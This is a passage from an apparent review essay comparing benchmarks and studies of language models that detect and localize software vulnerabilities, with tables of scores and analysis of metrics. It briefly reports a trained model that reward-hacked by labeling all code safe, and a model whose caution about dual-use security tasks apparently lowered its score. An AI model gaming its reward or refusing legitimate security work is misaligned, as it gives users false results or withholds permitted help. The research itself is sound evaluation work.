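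AWS says that the single-pass format measures a model's "intrinsic ability to understand code", but one pass does not isolate that ability as cleanly as this suggests. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 54% to 76% when only the prompt changed. Flagging less often can't fully explain the rise, because a model that flagged at random would stay near 50% on a balanced test however often it flagged. The direct prompt must have hidden some of the model's ability.

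AWS also argues that an agent can't make up for a lack of understanding by trying again, because no test can confirm that code is safe the way a working exploit confirms a flaw. This argument is fair for repeated guesses, but less convincing when the agent uses the extra steps to read a function's callers or run the code on an input, since it then has information it lacked on the first pass.

The environment-gated samples weaken the case for the function as a unit, because they can't be classified from the code alone. AWS therefore also supplies the environment, and reports that models did worse on these samples, often ignoring a network rule provided with the code. The benchmark is a good argument for testing a single judgement, but that judgement doesn't have to be about a function in isolation.

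### Function scores as a first filter

The most practical defence of function-level classification is to use it only as a first filter. The classifier could score every function with little compute, and a person or a more compute-intensive agent would then examine only the most suspicious ones. False alarms would matter less because this second stage can reject them.

Suppose a share b of functions are vulnerable, and a filter flags a share q of all functions, including a share r of the vulnerable ones. A reviewer who reads functions in random order reads about 1/b functions for each vulnerable one found. Reading only the flagged functions lowers this to q/(rb), which reduces the reading by a factor of r/q. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, 200 of them vulnerable, a filter that flags 1,000 functions and catches 140 of the vulnerable ones reduces the reading from 50 functions per vulnerable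 one to about 7. But the reviewer won't read the other 60 vulnerable functions, so a useful filter needs a high r as well as a high r/q.

The five detectors that Li, Li and colleagues tested in 2024 flagged about 80% of both vulnerable and harmless functions, so r/q was about 1 and they would have saved no reading. StarCoder2 did better on PrimeVul. With false positives limited to 0.5%, it found only about 72 flaws among 198 alarms, a poor result, but r/q was still almost 14. That makes it much better than chance at choosing the first 200 functions to read.

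Safdar and colleagues' results on recent Linux code are more encouraging. The test had 78 vulnerable functions and 1,805 others.

| Model | Flaws caught | Functions flagged | F1 | r/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 64 of 78 | about 92 | 0.75 | 17 |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 50 of 78 | about 53 | 0.76 | 23 |

Safdar and colleagues prefer UniXcoder-Base-Nine for its slightly higher F1, but CodeBERT would be the better first filter because a reviewer would find 14 more flaws by reading only 39 more functions. Zhang and Chen's agent cost about $1.70 per function. At that price, examining all 91,392 functions listed for Linux would cost roughly $150,000. If CodeBERT's rates held across the whole kernel, examining only the 5% of functions it flagged would cost less than $8,000.

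That condition is doubtful. The test is small, and near-copies could have inflated the result, since Linux developers apply the same fix to several versions of the kernel. The choice of safe functions also matters. *SastBench* (2026) points out that most harmless code is easy to dismiss, which makes detectors look more capable than they are. This matters less for a first filter, whose job is to dismiss easy code. But a project that already uses a static analysis tool needs help with the harder task of sorting real flaws from the tool's false warnings. AWS's results suggest that single judgements are still weak at this.

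A filter should also beat simple rules. In PrimeVul's training data, 9.4% of the longest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with about 3% overall, so flagging that fifth gives an r/q of about 3 without any model. But long functions take longer to read, so a ranking that mostly favours them may save little time. Comparing flaws found per line of code read would show whether a detector does more than favour long functions.

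## Whether supplying the surrounding code helps

If missing context is the main reason detectors fail, they should do much better when they can see the surrounding code. Several studies have tested this while still telling the detector which function to judge. Adding more code to the input has mostly left scores unchanged or lowered them. Letting a model search for the code it needs has worked better, but the models tested still got most pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions wrong.

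### Ways of choosing the context

A large repository doesn't fit in a prompt, so researchers have to select part of it. The simplest method uses the call graph, a map of which functions call which. For `parse_record`, it would add `read_len` and every function that calls `parse_record`.

Much of this extra code is irrelevant. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* that adding direct callees raised the average C prompt from 2,367 tokens to 4,785, and adding direct callers raised it to 4,586. Call graphs can also have gaps, and their tools found callers for only 221 of 451 functions. One likely reason is that C programs often call functions through pointers, and a tool that only reads the source can't always tell which function a pointer refers to. Missing callers are a serious problem when a flaw depends on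 the values a function can receive.

Similarity retrieval ranks the neighbours by how closely their text resembles the target function and keeps the top few. One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two functions share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Selecting surrounding code by the words it shares with the target function keeps the prompt short, but can miss relevant code. For example, `read_len` determines whether the length used in `parse_record` is safe, but it could be a one-line function that shares almost no words with `parse_record`.

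Program slices leave out code unrelated to a chosen operation, but they can still be long. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) limited their slices to two levels of callees, but the context averaged 13,249 tokens, compared with 1,574 for the function itself. They left out callers and instead marked the arguments that had no influence on the flaw. They used the known fix to decide where each slice should start, which is impossible for an undiscovered flaw because it has no known fix.

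Finally, an agent can read the function and choose which other code to request. This avoids a fixed rule about what is relevant, but it takes far more computation, and the agent may request the wrong code.

### Retrieved neighbours in VulEval

*VulEval* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large tests of whether surrounding code helps detect vulnerabilities. It covers 4,196 CVEs in C and C++ and has three tasks: label a function alone, identify the callers and callees related to the flaw, and label the function again with those callers and callees attached. A caller or callee counts as related if the commit that fixed the flaw also changed it.

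In the second task, similarity retrieval did little better than random selection. The first neighbour chosen by Jaccard similarity was related to the flaw 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a random choice. With five choices, Jaccard similarity found 71% of the related neighbours, and random selection found 69%.

The table gives F1 scores for the third task. "Related" means the detector received the neighbours changed in the fix, and "retrieved" means it received neighbours chosen by similarity. The last three columns come from a stricter test, in which all the test functions are newer than the training data.

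| Detector | Alone, random split | Related | Retrieved | Alone, split by date | Related | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CodeT5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| UniXcoder | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LineVul | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| PDBERT | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
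| PILOT | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Adding related neighbours usually helped, but this test is unrealistic because choosing them requires knowing the fix. They may also reveal the answer, since a function is more likely to have changed in a fix if its neighbours did. On the random split, five of the six fine-tuned models did worse with retrieved neighbours, which a real user could obtain, than with the function alone. On the split by date, retrieved neighbours improved four of the six, but none scored above 0.10.

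Wen and colleagues scored only the labels, not the reasoning. The labels are also indirect evidence of a flaw. In *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Lbath (2026) points out this limitation in both VulEval and a similar dataset, ReposVul.

### Adding callers and callees

ReposVul contains 6,134 CVEs from 1,491 projects, along with the callers and callees of the affected functions. Its builders used a language model and static analysis tools to separate each security fix from unrelated edits in the same commit. Lira and colleagues took 509 vulnerabilities from ReposVul and gave four models the function alone, with its callees, or with its callers.

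Supplying the surrounding code never produced a statistically significant improvement. On functions that had callees, GPT-4.1 Mini detected 74% of the flaws when given the function alone and 54% when also given the callees. Adding the callers lowered GPT-5 Mini's detection rate from 88% to 77%. The other six comparisons with the function alone, including all those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed no significant difference.

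However, every function in this test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close to that with the function alone, so surrounding code could hardly raise their scores. The two GPT models flagged fewer functions when they saw more code, but without safe functions, the test can't show whether they became worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code or just less likely to flag any function.

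Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, avoided this problem by using equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions from PrimeVul, TitanVul and CleanVul. They trained CodeBERT and UniXcoder with and without raw context (the unedited text of callers, callees and global variables). Adding this context lowered accuracy in all six comparisons.

| Dataset | CodeBERT, function alone | With raw context | UniXcoder, function alone | With raw context |
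|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| TitanVul | 54.4% | 53.9% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| CleanVul | 55.7% | 52.5% | 58.2% | 55.2% |

These drops are small, and the models could read only 1,024 tokens, so a long function left little room for context. The caller that would show whether the function was vulnerable might often have been cut off. The result is good evidence against pasting more code into a small model, but weak evidence about models that can read a whole file.

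F1 did not always reflect the harm from adding raw context. CodeBERT's accuracy on PrimeVul fell with raw context, but its F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.60 because it flagged more functions as vulnerable.

### Summaries and training in reasoning

Li, Zhang and colleagues then built CPRVul, which processes the context before passing it to the detector. GPT-4.1 writes a short security summary of each caller, callee and global variable. For example, it might describe a caller's data as unchecked input from the network. GPT-4.1 then scores each item's relevance to the target function, and CPRVul keeps the highest-scoring items that fit.

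The detector, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is trained on explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the fix and the CVE description, but during testing it gets only the function and the selected context.

CPRVul's accuracy was 67.8% on PrimeVul, 73.8% on TitanVul and 64.9% on CleanVul. These scores are 7 to 11 percentage points higher than those of UniXcoder given only the function, but UniXcoder is a much smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Removing parts of CPRVul while keeping the same 32-billion-parameter model is more informative.

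| Version | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CPRVul | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Without summaries and selection | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Without training on explanations | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Summarising and selecting the context added only about 2 points, while training on explanations added 13 to 21. Without that training, the model scored close to chance even with carefully selected context. If the version without summarising and selection was given no context, the 2 points are the gain from context on the same model. If it was given raw context, they are the gain from summarising and selecting it, and the study has no score for the same model given only the function.

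Selection didn't help the small models either. CodeBERT and UniXcoder were less accurate with the processed context than with the function alone on all three datasets. The study scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether CPRVul's explanations identified the right flaws.

### Plain prompts against agents in JitVul

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo et al., 2025) introduced JitVul, a benchmark that imitates a check run whenever a developer changes a function. It uses 879 CVEs from PrimeVul, covering 91 types of weakness. It provides each vulnerable function and its repaired version, along with the repository as it stood at the time.

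The study compared three methods. The first gave the model only the function. The second added the five callers and callees most similar to it, chosen with VulEval's retrieval method. The third was an agent that could list a function's callers or callees and read any function's definition. It alternated between writing down its reasoning and using one of these tools.

The table shows the share of pairs in which the method got both versions right. "Examples" means that the prompt included ten solved pairs.

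| Model and prompt | Function alone | With retrieved neighbours | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, examples | 4.4% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, both | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, basic | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 3.4% | 4.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 7.6% | 7.3% | 20.2% |
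| GPT-4o-mini, both | 11.8% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o agent scored almost 17 points higher than GPT-4o given only the function. But the agent always reasons step by step. Its lead shrank to about 4 points when the function-only prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to about 1 point when that prompt included examples as well. Most of the apparent benefit of context for GPT-4o therefore came from reasoning before answering. The GPT-4o-mini agent kept a larger lead with most prompts.

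Even these gains may not mean that the agents were better at telling the vulnerable and repaired versions apart. Yildiz and colleagues report a precision of around 50% for all the methods. On balanced pairs, a precision of exactly 50% means that a method flags repaired functions as often as vulnerable ones. The net score, pair-correct minus reversed, is then zero, because it equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of repaired functions flagged. Pairs with both versions flagged add equally to the two shares and cancel out.

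The GPT-4o agent with the basic prompt had an F1 of 0.58. If its precision was 50%, it flagged about 68% of the functions. Flagging that share at random would get 22% of pairs right, while the agent got 17.6%. Even at 52% precision, its net score would be only about 5 points. The plain prompt had scored so badly mainly because it flagged nearly everything.

The agents also used the tools unevenly. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.85 tool calls for vulnerable versions and 1.79 for repaired ones. JitVul doesn't check whether a correct label came from correct reasoning.

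### An agent that tests a suspicion

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, July 2026) reports the clearest gains from supplying surrounding code. It uses two models. A planner reads the target function, generates a hypothesis about what could go wrong and requests evidence. An explorer, a smaller model running locally, searches the repository and returns a short report with the relevant code. The planner then revises its hypothesis and either requests more evidence or classifies the function. To classify a function as vulnerable, it must describe a path from attacker-controlled input to the harm.

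For example, a `publish` method in the Python package `invenio-drafts-resources` checks that a user has permission to publish, so it looks safe on its own. DREA found that similar methods also pass the draft to the permission check. It then found that the default policy lets anyone publish. The check therefore didn't stop a user from publishing someone else's draft.

To evaluate DREA, Sun and Meng built RepoPairBench, a set of 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions from CVEs disclosed between 2021 and 2025. Each version of a function comes with the repository in its corresponding state. They also used GPT-4.1 to judge whether a correct "vulnerable" verdict was based on the documented flaw. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgements; one agreed with 96% of them and the other with 94%.

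| Planner model | Pairs right, function alone | Pairs right, DREA | Flaws caught, function alone | Flaws caught, DREA | Caught for the right reason, function alone | Caught for the right reason, DREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 42 | 39 | 80 | 23 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 34 | 54 | 59 | 29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 30 | 42 | 53 | 31 | 36 |

Every model's net score improved, by 28 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 for GLM-4.7 and 8 for GPT-5.2. With only 100 pairs, the two smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

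The gains are also much smaller when a detection counts only if the model's reasoning is correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 41 more flaws with DREA, but the number it caught for the right reason rose by only 13. The judge counted a plausible but different flaw as wrong. Still, many of the extra detections apparently didn't come from finding the missing evidence.

Sun and Meng ran two further versions with DeepSeek-V3.2 to see which part of DREA mattered.

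| What the model could see | Flaws caught | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs right | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 39% | 32% | 19% | 7 |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% | 16 |
| Whole repository, one agent | 73% | 64% | 24% | 9 |
| Whole repository, DREA | 80% | 45% | 42% | 35 |

The single agent had the same search tools as DREA but did worse than a model that read just one file. It accumulated an average of 442,000 tokens per function, while DREA's planner read 88,000, mostly from the explorer's reports. Sun and Meng think the raw code overwhelmed the single agent and made it flag too much. This is plausible, but the explorer is a different model and also passes on its own security observations, so shorter context isn't the only difference.

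The results for DREA and CPRVul differ on which flaws context helps detect. CPRVul's largest improvement over UniXcoder on PrimeVul was for permission and access-control flaws, where accuracy rose from 52% to 79%. On RepoPairBench, DREA got at most 20% of the access-control pairs right, despite its success with `publish`, and did best on flaws such as code injection, where untrusted data flows into a dangerous operation. The groups are small, and the two studies used different languages and measures, so neither result is a good guide to which flaws need context most.

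### Supplying context and using it

A detector can fail because its input lacked the code needed for a correct classification, or because it had that code and still classified it incorrectly. A low score with added context doesn't distinguish these cases.

*VULPO* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example of the first kind. A Linux driver function called `npcm8xx_gpio_fw` uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking whether it is null. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently judged the driver function safe when given only that function. When the prompt also included `devm_kasprintf` and the function it calls, which can return null if memory runs out, the model recognised the missing check.

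Their main experiment concerns the second kind. They collected pairs with code up to two calls away, along with relevant macros, types and global variables, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. A judge model rewarded it for the right verdict, the right location and an explanation of the cause. The trained model got 22.6% of pairs right, about three times as many as the original Qwen3-4B, and access to more code can't explain the difference.

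Rewards based only on the answer made the model worse. When the reward depended on naming the right type of weakness, the model learned to label everything safe, because that was easier than identifying a flaw. The successful training may have improved the model's analysis of the target function as well as its use of context. Replacing the context with code from an unrelated function would help separate these effects, since a model that used the context should then do worse.

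Li, Xu and colleagues found similar reasoning failures in larger models. They examined 21 cases in which DeepSeek-V3 correctly labeled repaired code safe but DeepSeek-R1 labeled it vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1 identified the fix in 19 of these cases but wrongly classified it as insufficient, and it missed the fix in the other two.

There is also some evidence that models can explain many flaws without context. Lira and colleagues had one person grade explanations that the models wrote from the function alone, and 243 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 251 explanations gave the correct type, location and cause. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that almost no flaw is recognisable from its function. However, the CVEs were public, so the model may have remembered them. An explanation can also match the official description without showing that dangerous input could reach the flawed code.

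### Is missing context the main cause?

On RepoPairBench, where a perfect detector would have a net score of 100, repository access closed about 30% of the gap between the function-only score and 100 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 10% for GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2. Missing context therefore hurt performance, but it doesn't look like the main limitation for these models.

Sun and Meng reach a similar conclusion and argue that reasoning is the bottleneck. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 used 37% more tokens on the flaws it missed than on those it caught. But the agent may also have searched longer because it never found the decisive code, so the higher token use doesn't rule out missing context.

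Results from Li, Xu and colleagues may support the view that missing context is the main cause of poor performance. With the function alone, most of their 13 models had an accuracy between 50% and 55%, and size made little difference. With sliced context and a new scoring method, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of pairs right, and larger models generally did better. The lack of context may have hidden the differences between models.

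This comparison doesn't prove that the surrounding code helped, though, because the prompt and the scoring also changed and could have contributed to the improvement. The prompt marked the suspicious statements, which the researchers had located using the fix. The scoring no longer counted false alarms on repaired code if they concerned a different flaw, but it now required the right explanation for a correct verdict on vulnerable code. A detector that couldn't tell the two versions apart would still score 50% under these rules, so DeepSeek-R1's higher score does show some ability to distinguish them.

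Context may matter more to stronger models, which can make better use of it. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that looks for logic vulnerabilities, such as operations that are safe or unsafe depending on how the rest of the application uses them. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 known flaws with full context, 13 without details about each function's immediate surroundings and 11 without repository-wide information. With GPT-5.4, the counts were 14, 9 and 8. These large losses probably overstate what context would add for vulnerabilities in general, because the system was designed around that context and targets flaws that especially need it.

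## What changes when the vulnerable code has to be found first

The tests of added context still specified which function the detector should judge. Searching a whole codebase adds two difficulties that function-level tests mostly leave out. Flaws are rare, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Someone also has to choose which code to read, and will miss any flaw in the files they don't open.

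### How rare flaws turn into false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80% of vulnerable functions and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a balanced test with 1,000 functions of each kind, it raises 800 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Its precision is 0.94 and its F1 is 0.86, which looks good.

Suppose the same detector scans a codebase of 20,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. It catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 5% of the other 19,990, or about 1,000 functions. Fewer than 1% of the flagged functions are vulnerable, so a reviewer would have to read about 126 of them for each real flaw.

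In general, if r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate (the share of functions that are vulnerable), then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on how f compares with rb. In the table, recall stays at 80% while the false positive rate falls.

| False positive rate | F1, balanced test | False alarms in the codebase | Precision in the codebase | F1 in the codebase |
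|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | about 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.89 | about 100 | 7.4% | 0.14 |
| 0.04% | 0.89 | about 8 | 50% | 0.62 |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the limit used in VD-S, more than nine alarms in ten are false. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only one harmless function in 2,500. On the balanced test, F1 rises by only 0.02 when the false positive rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, even though the reviewer gets 900 fewer false alarms.

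Other areas of security, such as intrusion detection, have the same problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too many examples of the rare class. It also recommends reporting false positives relative to the number of harmless items, so readers can see how much work the alarms would create.

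### Function-level detectors on whole files

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse ran function-level detectors on whole source files from Linux and Chromium. Their test set, VentiVul, described earlier, covers 200 recent CVEs, and about 2% of its functions are vulnerable. They trained LineVul and ReVeal on four datasets each, and the table shows four of the eight resulting detectors.

| Detector | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
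|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | Devign | 2.0% | 100% | 0.04 |
| LineVul | BigVul | 3.8% | 35% | 0.07 |
| ReVeal | Devign | 2.0% | 99% | 0.04 |
| ReVeal | BigVul | 5.3% | 24% | 0.09 |

The last row shows the best result of the eight. The two detectors trained on Devign did no better than flagging every function, which would give an F1 of about 0.04. Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open language models with roughly 16 to 33 billion parameters, and none had an F1 above 0.09 with any of three prompts.

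The low base rate explains very little of LineVul's poor score on VentiVul. When trained and tested on BigVul, LineVul had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.86. About 6% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, so its false positive rate there must have been about 0.2%. With the same error rates on VentiVul, its F1 would still be about 0.88. Instead, it caught 92 of the 263 vulnerable functions and flagged about 2,300 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 18%. Both kinds of error became far more common on unfamiliar code, as one would expect if LineVul had learned shortcuts specific to BigVul.

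The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested whether models could recognize a vulnerable function shown alone and whether they could find it in a whole file. It used 20 Linux CVEs with 25 vulnerable functions. GPT-5 called 14 of the 25 vulnerable when it saw each function alone. When it received the whole file and had to name the vulnerable functions, it named 16 functions, only one of which was among the 25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also called 14 vulnerable when they saw each function alone, but with the whole file, GPT-4o found none of the 25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found one.

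This drop exaggerates the difficulty of searching, because the models also flagged many repaired functions when given each function alone. In that setting, GPT-5 classified both versions correctly in only six pairs. The fall from six pairs to one is still a large loss, and the model's input included the relevant code both times.

Newer models handle whole files better. *Needles and haystacks* describes tests on known flaws by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in 7 of 8 attempts when given the full file containing CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code remotely. But it did so only after correcting a wrong first answer, and this was a single flaw.

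All these tests also start with a file known to contain a vulnerability, which makes them easier than searching a repository. Vulnerable functions are 40 times as common in VentiVul as in the invented codebase above.

### Choosing which files to report

Priyanshu and colleagues use "localization" to mean choosing which code to open, and treat it as a separate skill from judging the code. If an agent opens the right code in 30% of cases, it can find at most 30% of the flaws, however good its judgement is.

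Their Vulnerability Localization Benchmark (VLoc Bench), which gives an agent only a type of weakness and 15 commands, contains 500 tasks from 290 repositories.

One of the easier tasks concerns `serialize-javascript`, a small package with a cross-site scripting flaw in `index.js`. GPT-5.5 listed the files, read `index.js` in sections, searched for code that escapes dangerous characters, and named the right file. Llama-3.3-70B looked through the directories and ran several broad searches, but never read `index.js` closely and used up its commands without giving an answer.

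The table shows nine of the 31 systems that Priyanshu and colleagues tested. A system "clears" a repaired repository if it names no files.

| System | File F1 | Precision | Recall | Repaired repositories cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 | 28% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 0.298 | 0.219 | 3% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 0.305 | 0.211 | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 58% |
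| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.153 | 33% |
| Semgrep | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 74% |
| CodeQL | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 99% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |

Semgrep, a static analysis tool, scored higher with its default rules than 14 of the 27 language models, including GPT-5. Priyanshu and colleagues note that GPT-5 is cautious about security tasks that could also help attackers. That caution may partly explain its score. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored twice as high.

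Antares-3B has only 3 billion parameters but almost matches GPT-5.5 at localization. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right files at the end of a search (*Antares*, 2026). A run through all 500 vulnerable repositories cost $0.82, compared with $141 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. The model's performance is good evidence that localization is a separate skill, which a small model can learn without becoming generally capable. However, the same research group built Antares and VLoc Bench around the same task format, so Antares may do less well on other kinds of search.

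### Large repositories and short searches

Average file F1 across all models fell from 0.60 for repositories smaller than 100 KB to 0.06 for those larger than 10 MB. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a tiny package has few wrong files to choose from, but how the code is organised also matters. Tasks were easier when a few large files held most of the code than when it was spread widely. Of the tasks in which no model named a correct file, 78% involved large Go and Java repositories.

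Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that repository structure predicts scores better than the choice of model. Their comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the data include hundreds of repositories but only 27 models. Even with information about both, their statistical model explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

The limit of 15 commands is a more serious reason for caution. The median repository is 4.2 MB, and the models that the researchers ran on their own hardware could hold only 32,768 tokens at once, or about 3% of that repository at roughly four characters per token. Models that used more of their commands generally scored higher, and the strongest used nearly all of them.

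A longer search would probably help, but it's hard to say how much. GPT-5.5 used up its commands without answering in 16% of tasks, and in 48% it answered but named no correct file. More commands would give it a chance to answer in the first group. In the second, it may have read too little of the repository or misjudged the code it read.

The results describe a quick search by models available in mid-2026. Priyanshu and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because of the cost (Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost more than $600) and did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Sol.

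### Recognising that a flaw is gone

The models rank differently on repositories where the recorded flaw has been repaired. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort is the best at finding vulnerable files, but it reports no vulnerability in only 28% of the repaired repositories, and Antares-3B does so in 3%.

A high clearance rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either, because a model also counts as clearing the repository when it runs out of commands, hits an API error or refuses. Granite-4.0-1B clears every repaired repository because it never names a correct file and hardly attempts the task. Comparing how often a model names files before and after the fix is more informative, much like comparing the two versions in a pair test. The published results allow this comparison for some models.

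| Model | Named files in vulnerable repositories | Named files in repaired repositories | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71% | 42% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 72–81% | 3–12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 67% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Antares-3B | 98% | 97% | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 26% | −2 |

The range for GPT-5.5 covers its two effort settings. Antares-3B names files almost every time, whether or not the flaw is there. Its training rewarded naming the correct files, so it probably learned little about when to report nothing. Qwen3.5-122B names no files in 75% of repaired repositories, but this is less impressive than it looks because it also names none in 70% of vulnerable ones.

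GLM-5.2 shows by far the largest difference, although its file F1 is lower than GPT-5.5's. It may be better at detecting that a flaw is gone, but errors or refusals during the second run could also have inflated its result.

### Real flaws that count as mistakes

VLoc Bench treats the files changed by a fix as the correct answer, but, as in function datasets, fixes often change code that was never faulty. The median fix in VLoc Bench changed three files, and 15% changed ten or more. If only one of three changed files contained the flaw, an agent that named just that file would have a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. If only one of ten did, its F1 would be 0.18.

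This lowers recall, but it can't explain GPT-5.5's precision of only 0.31. An agent that named only the faulty file would have a precision of 1.00 if the fix changed that file.

Precision could also be low because the agent found a real flaw other than the recorded one. The most common weakness in VLoc Bench is uncontrolled use of resources, followed by improper input validation. Both categories are so broad that a large repository could easily contain several examples. An agent that found an unrecorded one would score zero on the vulnerable repository and be marked with a false positive on the repaired one.

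A study of ordinary software bugs suggests that this effect can be very large. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that developers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had ten models look for bugs in the old code. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those fixed bugs.

A panel of language models, told to demonstrate each bug with a working example, judged 84% of the unmatched reports to be real bugs. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it in 93% of the cases where both reached a conclusion. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect bug finder would reach only 26% to 47% precision on their test, because developers had not yet fixed many of the bugs.

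A wrong calculation is a bug even if no attacker can exploit it, so a similar panel would probably confirm less than 84% of reported vulnerabilities. But the study shows that precision measured against a list of known fixes can be a tenth of the true figure.

A benchmark can avoid relying on a list of known vulnerabilities by testing security properties instead. *MobileCybench* (2026) describes 495 executable checks of this kind for 13 Android applications. These checks can detect vulnerabilities that nobody knew about when the checks were written, so an agent can get credit for an unexpected discovery, but only if the flaw violates a property that someone wrote a check for.

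### Finding both ends of the path

VulnGym, by Ji and colleagues, requires a path through the code instead of a list of files. The path runs from the entry point, where outside input arrives, to the critical operation, where that input does harm. In the chat application Open WebUI, for example, text from a user's prompt passes through several components before the program inserts it into a web page without making it safe.

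VulnGym gives agents the advisory's description, so they know what the flaw is and only have to find where it is. This gives them a considerable advantage over the agents in VLoc Bench, but it means VulnGym doesn't test whether an agent would have suspected the flaw without the description.

The hard cases are the 31 with at least nine steps in the path. In a test that did not include the strongest models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands found seven of them, the most of any combination of model and agent software. The other eight combinations found between two and five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found fewer with Claude Code than with OpenHands (three versus seven), while GLM-5.2 found more (four versus two). The agent software may matter, but with so few cases, some of these differences could be due to chance.

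Ji and colleagues sorted the 347 failures on the hard cases by how close the agent came:

| Result | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Neither end in the right file | 27% |
| At least one right file, but no right line | 30% |
| Critical operation found, entry point missed | 23% |
| Entry point found, critical operation missed | 9% |
| No usable answer | 11% |

Some of these failures may be due to the strict five-line limit, under which an agent that understood the flaw but cited a neighbouring function as the entry point would fail. But in more than a quarter of the failures, the agent reached neither of the right files despite having a description of the flaw.

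Three further tasks isolate the steps by supplying part of the answer. The table gives the best result for each across the nine combinations.

| Supplied | To be found | Right file | Right line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical operation | Entry point | 30% | 19% |
| Entry point | Critical operation | 51% | 30% |
| Both | Steps between them | – | 54% |

Agents were better at tracing input forwards to the harm than at tracing backwards to the input's source. When they had both ends of the path, the agent that recovered the most intermediate steps found 54% of them, but only a fifth of the steps it listed were in the reference. Deciding where to start is therefore only part of the difficulty.

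Surprisingly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands found both ends of 15% of the hard paths when it had the advisory, but only 2% of the entry points when it had the exact location of the critical operation. A written description of the flaw apparently helped it much more than knowing one end of the path. If so, agents without a description would probably do much worse than VulnGym's main results suggest.

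### What happens when the search is narrower

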